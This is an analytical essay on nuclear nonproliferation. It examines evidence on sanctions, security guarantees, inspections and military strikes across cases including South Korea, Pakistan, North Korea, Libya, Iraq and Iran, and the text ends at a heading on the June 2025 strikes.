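South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany are famous partly because the pressure on them worked, so they can't show how often such pressure works. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller tried to find out using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions. He analyzed how a country's economic and security dependence on the United States related to whether it pursued nuclear weapons, and compared the years before and after the threat of sanctions became credible. He also examined South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

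Miller dates that change to the late 1970s. Laws passed in 1976 and 1977 required the United States to cut off most economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside the rules. Before then, an ally could hope that a friendly president would overlook such trade. Allies had less reason to expect this after the laws passed, although presidents could still obtain waivers, as they later did for Pakistan.

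According to the study, the threat of sanctions has deterred dependent states from starting weapons programmes since the late 1970s, but sanctions imposed on programmes already under way have not stopped them. A selection effect explains the difference, because the states most vulnerable to sanctions tend not to start programmes, and those that do start are less likely to give in. In a dissertation on the same question, Miller (2014) concludes that the threat of sanctions accounts for most of the decline in the number of countries seeking the bomb.

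In a 2018 book that also covers earlier sanctions, Miller found that sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases once a programme had started. Miller thinks South Korea and Taiwan backed down because they began their programmes before the American threat was credible and so did not expect sanctions. Sanctions can also work if they are worse than the government expected, for instance because many countries join in.

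The timing is the weakest part of the argument, because several things changed at about the time Congress acted. The NPT came into force in 1970, and nuclear exporters formed their suppliers' group in the mid-1970s. In the reviews that Saunders and colleagues collect, Fuhrmann notes that Miller's results look similar whether or not the models account for NPT membership, which makes it less likely that the treaty alone explains them. But the treaty's existence could have changed the rules even for countries that had not joined, and the models can't easily separate that effect from the effect of the laws. The models also rest on few events, since by Bleek's count only 17 countries ever launched a programme.

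### Why it is better to act early

Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, studied both how countries move towards nuclear weapons and how they turn back. They used a multistate model, a statistical method that here estimates what makes countries more or less likely to move between having no programme, an active programme and a finished weapon. They found that the non-proliferation regime (the NPT and the institutions around it) discourages countries without a programme from pursuing or acquiring weapons, but also makes countries that already have a programme less likely to give it up.

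The latency result suggests a reason. A country with more latency is more likely to pursue a bomb and to acquire one, but also more likely to reverse course, because it could easily restart. The regime makes restarting harder, so a government that gives up its programme may be giving it up permanently. A selection effect like the one in Miller's results could produce the same pattern. Either way, a prohibition helps most before a programme begins and may help less once a state has started.

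### Other reasons for abstaining

The simplest rival explanation, that most countries never much wanted the bomb, must be true of many of the states that never explored a programme. The bomb costs a great deal, and a country without a serious enemy gains little from it. But lack of interest does not explain why dependence on the United States mattered after American threats hardened, and it plainly does not fit Park or the Taiwanese military.

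Security guarantees do not fully explain why these countries never built a bomb either. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all moved some way towards nuclear weapons while they had American guarantees. Guarantees seem to have worked best when the United States also threatened to withdraw them, so it is difficult to credit reassurance or coercion alone.

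Etel Solingen offers a third explanation, based on domestic politics. She argues that governments which stake their survival on trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear programmes because a programme would drive both away. Many of these governments also depend on the United States, so her explanation and Miller's predict restraint in much the same places. The timing somewhat favours Miller's, since a change in American law should matter less if leaders were already protecting their trade. Solingen's better explains why a government let itself become dependent.

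Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in a 2015 article that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop the spread of the bomb, and Coe restates the argument in the roundtable edited by Saunders and colleagues. If the United States had let its allies build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies do the same. Neither superpower would have gained much on the other, and both would have lost influence over their allies, so both did better if each restrained its own allies.

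There is evidence that American leaders thought this way. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons, and American officials later feared that a South Korean bomb would prompt the Soviet Union or China to arm North Korea. In the mid-1960s a presidential committee recognised that the United States could curb proliferation only with Soviet cooperation. Miller puts more weight on the fear, after China's test, that each new nuclear power would lead to others. The two accounts are compatible, but only Coe and Vaynman's explains why countries in the Soviet camp also abstained.

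The superpowers colluded to stop other states from building nuclear weapons while keeping their own, so a small state that refused had no rival patron to turn to. This makes the record less encouraging for anyone who wants to restrain the great powers themselves, because no stronger state would exist to enforce a prohibition on them.

### Japan and the capability that remains

South Korea's complaint about Japan was fair. Japan was already building a reprocessing plant in 1975, a year before it ratified the NPT. In 1977, after hard negotiations, the United States let Japan start the plant, and an agreement signed in 1987 gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. Japan now also enriches uranium. It owns roughly 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, eight or nine of them in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA assumes that a bomb takes about eight kilograms,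 so the domestic stock alone would be enough for about a thousand bombs.

All of this is lawful. The NPT forbids Japan to turn the plutonium into a bomb, and inspectors would probably notice if it began to divert any. The prohibition has stopped Japan from building a weapon, but the plants and expertise still give it most of the capability to do so. The practical question for Japan's neighbours is how much warning they would get if it decided to build one.

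Civilian nuclear power can also keep a state from building a bomb. The Belfer Center argues that a country with nuclear power stations is easier for foreign intelligence to watch and has more to lose from sanctions, which could cripple its energy supply. It finds that such countries have not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire the bomb. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's finding about civilian cooperation agreements, though signing an agreement for nuclear help is different from running a mature power industry.

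### Allies reconsider

Dependence on American protection restrains allies only while they expect that protection to last. In April 2023 the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments of its forces, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. In *The End of Inhibition*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) see this as a sign that the United States must offer more to secure the same restraint. They expect its influence to keep shrinking as China grows and American politics becomes less predictable. Miller (2024) was less worried about Japan and South Korea, because the United States still had leverage as their protector and would probably use it. He saw more danger in the Middle East, where the United States relies more on sanctions, which have been losing their force.

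Allies have since voiced doubts about American protection more openly. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern options, including those related to nuclear weapons. Germany's incoming chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted talks with France and Britain about sharing nuclear protection. Such sharing would reduce the American leverage that Gerzhoy describes, even without a German bomb.

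In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to South Korean uranium enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. South Korean sources that Burr cited in 2017 already thought the country could make a testable device in six to nine months. If the process succeeds, South Korea will get, with American consent, the kind of plant that Park gave up in 1976.

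## Pakistan, North Korea and Libya: sanctions against programmes under way

By Miller's count, American sanctions against nuclear programmes already under way succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. Estimates of the success rate of sanctions in general range from 4 to 56 percent, so it is unclear whether this is worse than usual.

### How often sanctions work

The most widely cited estimate is that sanctions at least partly succeed about a third of the time. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000. They split some of these by target, goal or phase, which made 204 observations, and found at least partial success in 70. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then counted it as a success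 if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. An observation therefore counted as a success if the government achieved part of its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) rechecked an earlier edition of the same data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the 40. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and if no other explanation was more credible. Of the 35 cases he rejected, he found that force had settled 18, including the Second World War, which the data listed as a success for Allied sanctions. In eight others the target made no real concession, six were commercial disputes, and three were unclear. Pape kept South Korea's cancellation of its French reprocessing plant as one of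 the five successes, but rejected the Taiwan case because Taiwan broke its promise to stop reprocessing.

Much of the gap between the two estimates arises because Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, while Pape asked whether they succeeded by themselves. Governments usually combine sanctions with other kinds of pressure, so Pape's test is too strict for deciding whether to use them at all, but it is the right test for a proposal to enforce a prohibition with sanctions alone.

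Later data include many more threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The target gave in at least partly in 27 percent of cases. The figure rises to 56 percent if negotiated settlements count as successes and cases with no known outcome are excluded. On that broader definition, 45 percent of the successes came before anyone imposed sanctions. But nearly half of all cases were trade disputes, in which a government can back down without risking its security.

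| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204, from 1914 to 2000 | Goal at least partly met, with a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115, from 1914 to 1990 | Target concedes, and nothing else explains it better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412, from 1945 to 2005 | Target gives in, fully or partly | 27% |
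| Morgan and colleagues, broad | 1,024 with a known outcome | Target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 56% |

Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, see signs of a selection effect in a still larger collection of 1,547 cases. Before the 1970s, contrary to what might be expected, large countries did not sanction small ones most often, and the researchers suspect this was because a threat was usually enough. As world trade opened up, small countries found other partners and threats became less effective, so large countries had to carry out more of them. This fits Miller's conclusion, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, that the threat of sanctions is better at deterring states from starting programmes than actual sanctions are at stopping programmes already under way.

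The average success rates for sanctions do not describe a state that thinks its survival depends on a weapon. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 51 percent of the time when the demand was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 percent of the time when it was a major change of policy. Their earlier edition classed nuclear non-proliferation as a modest goal, but Pakistan's government would not have seen it that way. Sanctions also succeeded more often against friends (46 percent) than against adversaries (19 percent), because friends had more trade and aid to lose.

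Hufbauer and colleagues also say that sanctions are weaker when the sanctioning government wants something else from the target, or when another power helps the target withstand the pressure. Pakistan benefited mainly from America's competing interests, and North Korea from Chinese and later Russian help.

### Pakistan and the Afghan war

In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India and lost East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh. A month later the new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's nuclear scientists in Multan and reportedly told them to build a bomb within three years. Perkovich (2006), in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them*, thinks Bhutto wanted to match India's power and to counterbalance Pakistan's own army. Bhutto had said in 1965 that if India got the bomb, Pakistanis would "eat grass" to get one of their own. The programme therefore began before India's 1974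 test, which made the bomb seem more urgent, although Pakistani officials later insisted that the test had started it.

The test also made the bomb harder to get, because suppliers tightened their export rules. Pakistan, like South Korea, had been negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant, and the Ford administration used similar methods to stop the sale. It offered Pakistan attack aircraft in exchange for giving up the plant, and pressed France to withdraw. Canada announced that it would stop supplying fuel for Pakistan's power reactor near Karachi. France cancelled the contract in August 1978.

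By then Pakistan had another route. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch firm, had written to Bhutto after the Indian test to offer help with uranium enrichment. Khan returned to Pakistan for good in January 1976 and provided blueprints for a European centrifuge plant. While American diplomats concentrated on the French plant, Khan's engineers were secretly building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Denial had worked against the plutonium route, but it came too late to keep the centrifuge designs out of Pakistan.

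The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in 1977 under its new laws against trade in reprocessing and enrichment technology. It resumed aid after France pulled out of its reprocessing deal with Pakistan, then cut it off again in April 1979 over enrichment. Weeks earlier, senior State Department officials had judged the prospects of restraining the programme "poor", as the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* recounts. According to *Maintain Impediments*, the Carter administration was by mid-1979 settling on a policy of responding toughly only to a nuclear test, which left Pakistan free to do almost everything short of one.

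In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance. President Jimmy Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, rejected as too little. In 1981 Congress allowed the president to waive the ban on aid, and Ronald Reagan's administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion over six years. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* finds that the administration never seriously considered the kind of sanctions later used against Iran and North Korea. The administration hoped that a close relationship would at least discourage Pakistan from testing a nuclear weapon.

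Congress was less patient, and the Reagan administration encouraged the Pressler Amendment to head off harsher measures. This law allowed aid to continue as long as the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this until 1989, to the discomfort of some of their own officials. Perkovich dates Pakistan's basic weapon capability to 1987. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush said he could no longer certify this, and the aid stopped.

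American enforcement varied with the course of the Afghan war, while Pakistan's programme kept advancing. In the earlier inequality, q was close to zero while Pakistan was learning to build a bomb, and rose only afterwards. A book review in South Asian Voices describes five American presidents who knew about the programme and opposed it, but none of whom would make stopping it the top priority.

The United States may still have had some influence on what Pakistan did with its capability. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) argues that American officials tried to stop Pakistan and, when that failed, tried to prevent tests and further steps towards a usable arsenal. Pakistan did not test until 28 May 1998, more than ten years after it became able to build a bomb. But India had not tested since 1974 either, and Pakistan tested only 17 days after India resumed, despite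 President Bill Clinton's offer of aid and other rewards for holding back.

The United States imposed new sanctions after Pakistan's 1998 tests, then waived them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it needed Pakistan again. It had long known that Pakistan had helped other countries' nuclear programmes. Wolfsthal (2004) wrote in *Keeping a Nuke Peddler in Line* that Pakistan's help in the war on terror mattered more to the United States than its sales of nuclear technology.

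Even consistent sanctions might not have been enough. Perkovich can hardly imagine how anyone could have dissuaded Pakistan from following India, though he leaves open whether steady pressure of several kinds could have changed its course. The 1990 sanctions also did some harm. Many Pakistanis resented being punished for a programme that the United States had tolerated while it was convenient, and Perkovich thinks this made officials worry less about non-proliferation rules. Khan's network flourished during the 1990s, and its customers included North Korea and Libya.

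### North Korea's bargain and its collapse

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. In June, just before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it. After a crisis in which the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, the two countries signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

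Under the agreement, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant and let inspectors watch them. In return, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The United States would also ease sanctions and move towards normal relations. North Korea was to dismantle its own plants as the new reactors neared completion.

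The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. North Korea stopped work on two larger reactors that could have made material for many bombs a year, and never finished them. But it secretly began enriching uranium in the late 1990s, with help from Khan. The United States had fallen behind on its own promises by then. It delayed easing sanctions, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. Miller, writing for CNAS, emphasises that the American delays came before the secret enrichment. That order doesn't prove that the delays caused the cheating, since North Korea may have wanted a second route to the bomb anyway.

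In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of the enrichment work. The consortium stopped the fuel oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, left the NPT. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The freeze was valuable because it delayed that bomb, but neither side used the time to settle the dispute.

According to Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, China kept the UN Security Council from acting on North Korea's withdrawal for more than three years. The council imposed sanctions only after the country's first nuclear test. The first sanctions covered arms, nuclear equipment and luxury goods. By 2017 the council had also banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and capped its imports of refined oil. The country's recorded exports fell by about nine-tenths in two years. North Korea carried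 out its sixth nuclear test in September 2017, and in November it tested a missile with the range to reach the whole of the United States.

One reason the sanctions failed is that they came so late. Hufbauer and colleagues point out that the United States had restricted trade with North Korea since the Korean War, so it had little left to take away. China, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade, had far more to withhold. It voted for every round of UN sanctions but enforced them unevenly, and it protected North Korea from UN investigations into sanctions evasion. Ford, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, believes that China and Russia do not mind the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. A less hostile explanation is that Chinese leaders dislike the North Korean bomb but fear the collapse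 of a neighbouring state more. Either way, China avoids pressure that might threaten the regime.

North Korea also found new sources of income. Its ships transfer coal and oil at sea to hide where the cargo came from, and its workers abroad send home wages. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, and the FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Poor North Koreans bear most of the remaining hardship. Pape observed that even unpopular rulers can often protect themselves and their supporters by shifting the burden of sanctions onto people with no power.

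Russia's war in Ukraine weakened the sanctions further. Russia had voted for them as a permanent member of the Security Council, but it was now buying shells and missiles from North Korea, which also sent soldiers to fight for it in 2024. In March of that year Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had documented breaches of the sanctions, and in June the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty.

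North Korea declared its nuclear status irreversible in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that by 2025 the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. In September 2025 its leader, Kim Jong Un, said he would talk to the United States if it stopped demanding that he disarm. Sanctions have made the arsenal more expensive and perhaps smaller than it would have been, but since 2006 they have not persuaded North Korea to give up any weapons.

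### Why Libya gave up its programme

On 19 December 2003, Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler since 1969, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. People who think sanctions work often cite this case. Kaur (2025) notes that many observers attributed the decision to international sanctions, which together had crippled Libya's economy and isolated the country.

Most of the sanctions on Libya had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In 1979 the United States began to penalise Libya for supporting terrorism, and in 1986 it banned nearly all trade with the country. The UN imposed an arms embargo and a ban on flights in 1992 because Gaddafi refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing Pan Am Flight 103. According to a briefing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a 1996 US law was the first to tie sanctions on Libya to its weapons programmes.

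The timing does not suggest that hardship alone stopped the programme. Libya began buying centrifuges from Khan's network around 1997, when the UN sanctions were at their height. It handed over the bombing suspects in 1999, and the UN immediately suspended the sanctions. Pape had written in 1997 that sanctions might plausibly secure the handover, because giving up two suspects threatened neither Libya's security nor its government. Gaddafi kept the nuclear programme until 2003.

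Libya made very little progress in those years. It ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but inspectors who arrived after the announcement found many of the parts still in crates. Its engineers had set up a few small groups of machines for testing and had not enriched any uranium. Khan's network had also sold it a bomb design, which the Libyans said they lacked the expertise to assess. Gaddafi gave up a programme that might have taken many more years to produce a weapon, if it ever did.

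The secret talks began in March 2003, when Libyan envoys approached British intelligence shortly before the United States invaded Iraq. In October American and allied authorities diverted a ship, the BBC China, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The seizure showed Gaddafi how much Britain and the United States knew, and he soon let their experts visit his weapons sites. Supporters of the Iraq war argue that fear of an invasion changed his mind. But Libyan envoys had already offered to give up chemical weapons in 1999, during secret talks with the Clinton administration, which wanted to settle the airliner bombing first.

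American sanctions probably mattered most as a bargaining chip. They kept American oil companies and their technology out of Libya, and only the United States could lift them. Hufbauer and colleagues treat the promise to lift them as an incentive that helped persuade Libya to hand over the suspects and later to give up its weapons programmes. The Arms Control Association's *Bombs, Carrots, and Sticks* also credits a mixture of sanctions and rewards. The threat of force may have hastened the deal, and the state of the programme meant that Gaddafi gave up little by accepting it. The same offer probably would not have worked on a ruler who already had a bomb.

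South Africa did give up finished bombs, though mainly for reasons other than sanctions. It built six during the 1970s and 1980s, when its white minority government was fighting in Angola against forces supported by the Soviet Union and up to 50,000 Cuban troops. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw, and the Soviet threat soon faded. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the weapons dismantled, and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. Foreign governments had imposed heavy sanctions over apartheid, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, so the sanctions may have contributed. He was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule, and some historians suspect that his government did not want its successors to inherit the bomb.

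### What Gaddafi's fall taught other governments

In 2011 NATO aircraft, with American support, intervened against Gaddafi's army as it was crushing an uprising. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October, less than eight years after he had given up his weapons programmes in return for an end to sanctions and informal assurances about his security. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the bargain with Libya was a way of disarming a country before invading it. Many commentators have since argued that other governments learned from Gaddafi's death never to disarm.

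Gaddafi's fall in 2011 can't explain why North Korea built the bomb, because North Korea had already tested two by then. At most it made Kim's government more determined to keep its weapons. North Korean officials also had an interest in citing Libya, since it gave them a respectable reason for a decision they had already made. Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, so Libya's example did not deter every government from a deal. But Iran kept some of its centrifuges, whereas Gaddafi had shipped his out of the country.

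Keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi. Given its progress by 2003, Libya might still not have had a usable weapon in 2011. Even so, a ruler considering disarmament today has reason to be wary because the assurances Gaddafi received did not save him, whether or not a bomb would have.

In his article for CNAS, Miller groups Libya with Iraq, North Korea and Iran as states that the United States punished after they had made concessions. The United States renewed sanctions on Iran in 2018 while Iran was keeping its agreement. Each such decision makes the next American offer less believable. Miller quotes Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official, on targets who conclude that "there is almost nothing that they can do" to satisfy the other side.

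Miller suggests involving Congress earlier, so that its members are less likely to undo an agreement later, and delivering sanctions relief quickly. Export credits and clear legal guidance for companies afraid to trade with a country just released from sanctions could help with the relief. Miller's most difficult suggestion is to put non-proliferation ahead of other disputes with the same government. The United States intervened in Libya because Gaddafi was threatening to massacre his opponents, and had no new complaint about nuclear weapons. It would have had to stay out of Libya to keep its assurance to him in full.

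Statistical work gives some support to offering more and threatening less. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics compared policies towards states with weapons programmes from 1945 to 2012 and found that lasting commitments to cooperate did most to reverse programmes. Coercion sometimes worked, but it carried the greatest risk of making the target speed up, because a threatened government has more reason to want a deterrent. Selection may explain part of this result, since governments tend to offer cooperation to states they think will accept it and to coerce those they think will resist. Petrovics also counts small steps back from a weapon as reversals, so the term could cover both a state that slowed its work for a while and one that dismantled everything.

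## Iraq and Iran: inspections, agreements and air strikes

Iraq and Iran have between them faced almost every measure that outsiders can use against a nuclear programme. Other governments have refused to sell them equipment, cut off their trade, sent inspectors and bombed their plants. They also negotiated a detailed agreement with Iran. Both countries wanted at least the option of a bomb, and neither is known to have built one, but it is hard to say which of these measures prevented it.

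### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-designed research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, that was nearly ready to start up. Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged the site the previous September, early in the Iran-Iraq War. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

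Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb ten years later, so many people count the attack as a success. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and judged it less favourably. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been there to monitor it. Saddam Hussein was interested in a bomb but committed people and money to a weapons programme only after the attack. In September 1981 he released from detention Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who went on to run a secret effort to enrich uranium.

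The programme reportedly grew from 400 staff and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 staff and $10 billion afterwards. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s, gave these figures in a 2003 television interview. They warrant some caution because his 2002 prediction to the US Senate, that Iraq would have enough uranium for three bombs by 2005, was badly wrong. But inspectors later confirmed that thousands of people had worked on the programme.

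Jafar's engineers relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, a method used in the Manhattan Project. Powerful magnets bend the paths of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The method is slow and uses a great deal of electricity. It suited Iraq because local factories could make much of the equipment, and foreign suppliers thought the method was obsolete and so weren't looking out for it. Iraq later also began work on centrifuges, with help from German engineers.

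Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Whether Israel gained from this depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, found in captured Iraqi records that by 1978 Saddam already wanted a bomb to cancel out Israel's, so that Arab armies could fight a conventional war. Iraq might therefore have started a weapons programme anyway, with a working reactor to help it, though that programme would have been harder to hide.

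### What inspectors found in Iraq

The IAEA inspected Tuwaitha regularly throughout the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. Its inspectors saw only what Iraq declared, and Iraq was doing some of its secret nuclear work in other buildings at the same complex.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders ordered a crash effort to make a single bomb by the following spring. They planned to use highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring, including some that France had supplied. American bombing interrupted the effort in January 1991 but missed most of the wider programme. According to the US Air Force's survey of the air war, planners started with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later uncovered more than twenty.

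The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Inspectors could go wherever they wanted, and the UN kept up a near-total trade embargo to make Iraq cooperate. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying separation equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September they found the nuclear programme's records in Baghdad, and when they refused to give the papers back, Iraqi troops held them in a car park for four days. The inspectors later demolished the main weapons plant, and by early 1994 they had removed all the weapons-usable uranium.

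After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for what was left of its weapons programmes. It concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since, although he hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Inspectors had found and destroyed what the bombing missed, while the embargo had kept Iraq from buying replacements and given it a reason to let the inspectors in.

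Few governments would accept such terms without first losing a war, and the embargo badly harmed ordinary Iraqis. The United States also weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate in 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. When they returned four years later, the programme had been over for more than a decade, but they could not prove this to governments that expected Saddam to cheat.

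### Attacks on nuclear sites since 1941

Osirak is the most famous of several nuclear sites that states have attacked. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) compiled the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, as the United States considered attacking China's. The attacks include Allied raids on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's wartime project, Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraq. Most took place while the countries were already at war. States were more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, countries that they had fought before, that were highly autocratic, or whose foreign policies were very different from their own.

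Selection effects make it hard to measure whether attacks work. Attackers choose the enemies they fear most, which may be the ones most determined to get a bomb. But attackers also prefer targets they can destroy, which makes force look more effective than it would be against a large, scattered programme.

The clearest success, Israel's destruction of a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007, came after the period the dataset covers. Syria had been building the reactor in secret with North Korean help and apparently had no other way to make bomb material. It bulldozed the ruins and did not try again. Israel said nothing publicly for more than ten years, so Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could choose not to retaliate without being openly humiliated. Iran was a much harder target because it had several enrichment sites, one of them inside a mountain, and could make its own centrifuges.

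### Iran halts its weapons work

Iran had a secret weapons project, the Amad Plan, in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. In late 2003 Iran halted organised work on weapons and suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. It also began to apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and lets them visit sites a country has not declared.

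American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed its exposure. Fear may also have contributed, since American troops had just overthrown the governments of two of Iran's neighbours, Afghanistan and Iraq. The two motives are hard to separate because the exposure and the invasion of Iraq came within eight months of each other. Iran kept the expertise. Officials from the halted programme, known as the Amad Plan, moved to a new defence research organisation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026).

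The talks with the Europeans failed, and in 2006 Iran resumed enrichment. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which passed six resolutions by 2010, four of them imposing sanctions. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. None of this stopped the programme, which grew from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. Iran also recovered from sabotage, replacing about 1,000 centrifuges wrecked around 2010 by Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together.

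### The 2015 deal

In 2013, Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and the United States stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment entirely. Iran accepted an interim freeze that November. In July 2015 it reached a full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kilograms of it in gas form, and do no enrichment at Fordow, its plant inside a mountain. For ten years it would run only about 5,000 centrifuges. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium and filled it with concrete, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and resumed applying the Additional Protocol. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions in January 2016.

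The deal's main aim was to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, from two or three months to about a year, so that other governments would have time to respond. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, objected that the limits would expire and Iran could then lawfully build a much larger programme. Iran would still have been subject to NPT inspections and bound by its promise never to build a bomb, but it could have got close to one much faster. The deal gained time, as the freeze on North Korea's plutonium had done.

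President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, aiming for a tougher agreement. The IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the deal's limits, and Iran stayed within them for about another year before it began to exceed them.

Iran took two of its largest nuclear steps after attacks that it blamed on Israel. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan, and within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent and stop applying the Additional Protocol. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent. Iran may also have wanted bargaining power, because talks on restoring the deal had just begun.

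The table compares the programme at three points in time. The stockpile figure for June 2025 is from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The centrifuge count is from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, cited in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | June 2025 |
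| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest enrichment level | 20% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Stock of enriched uranium | about 10 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes | 9.9 tonnes |
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | about 6,000 | nearly 22,000 |
| Time to enrich enough for one bomb | 2 to 3 months | about a year | days |

Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach bomb grade. When the attacks of June 2025 began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

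Iran faced severe sanctions both before 2015 and after 2018, yet it accepted limits in the first period and abandoned them in the second. Before 2015 the major powers acted together, and the United States offered to lift sanctions and tolerate some enrichment. After 2018 the United States acted largely alone, having just broken the 2015 agreement. One country's experience isn't enough to tell which difference mattered more, but sanctions seem to have worked as something that could be lifted in exchange for limits, much as they did with Libya.

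### The strikes of June 2025

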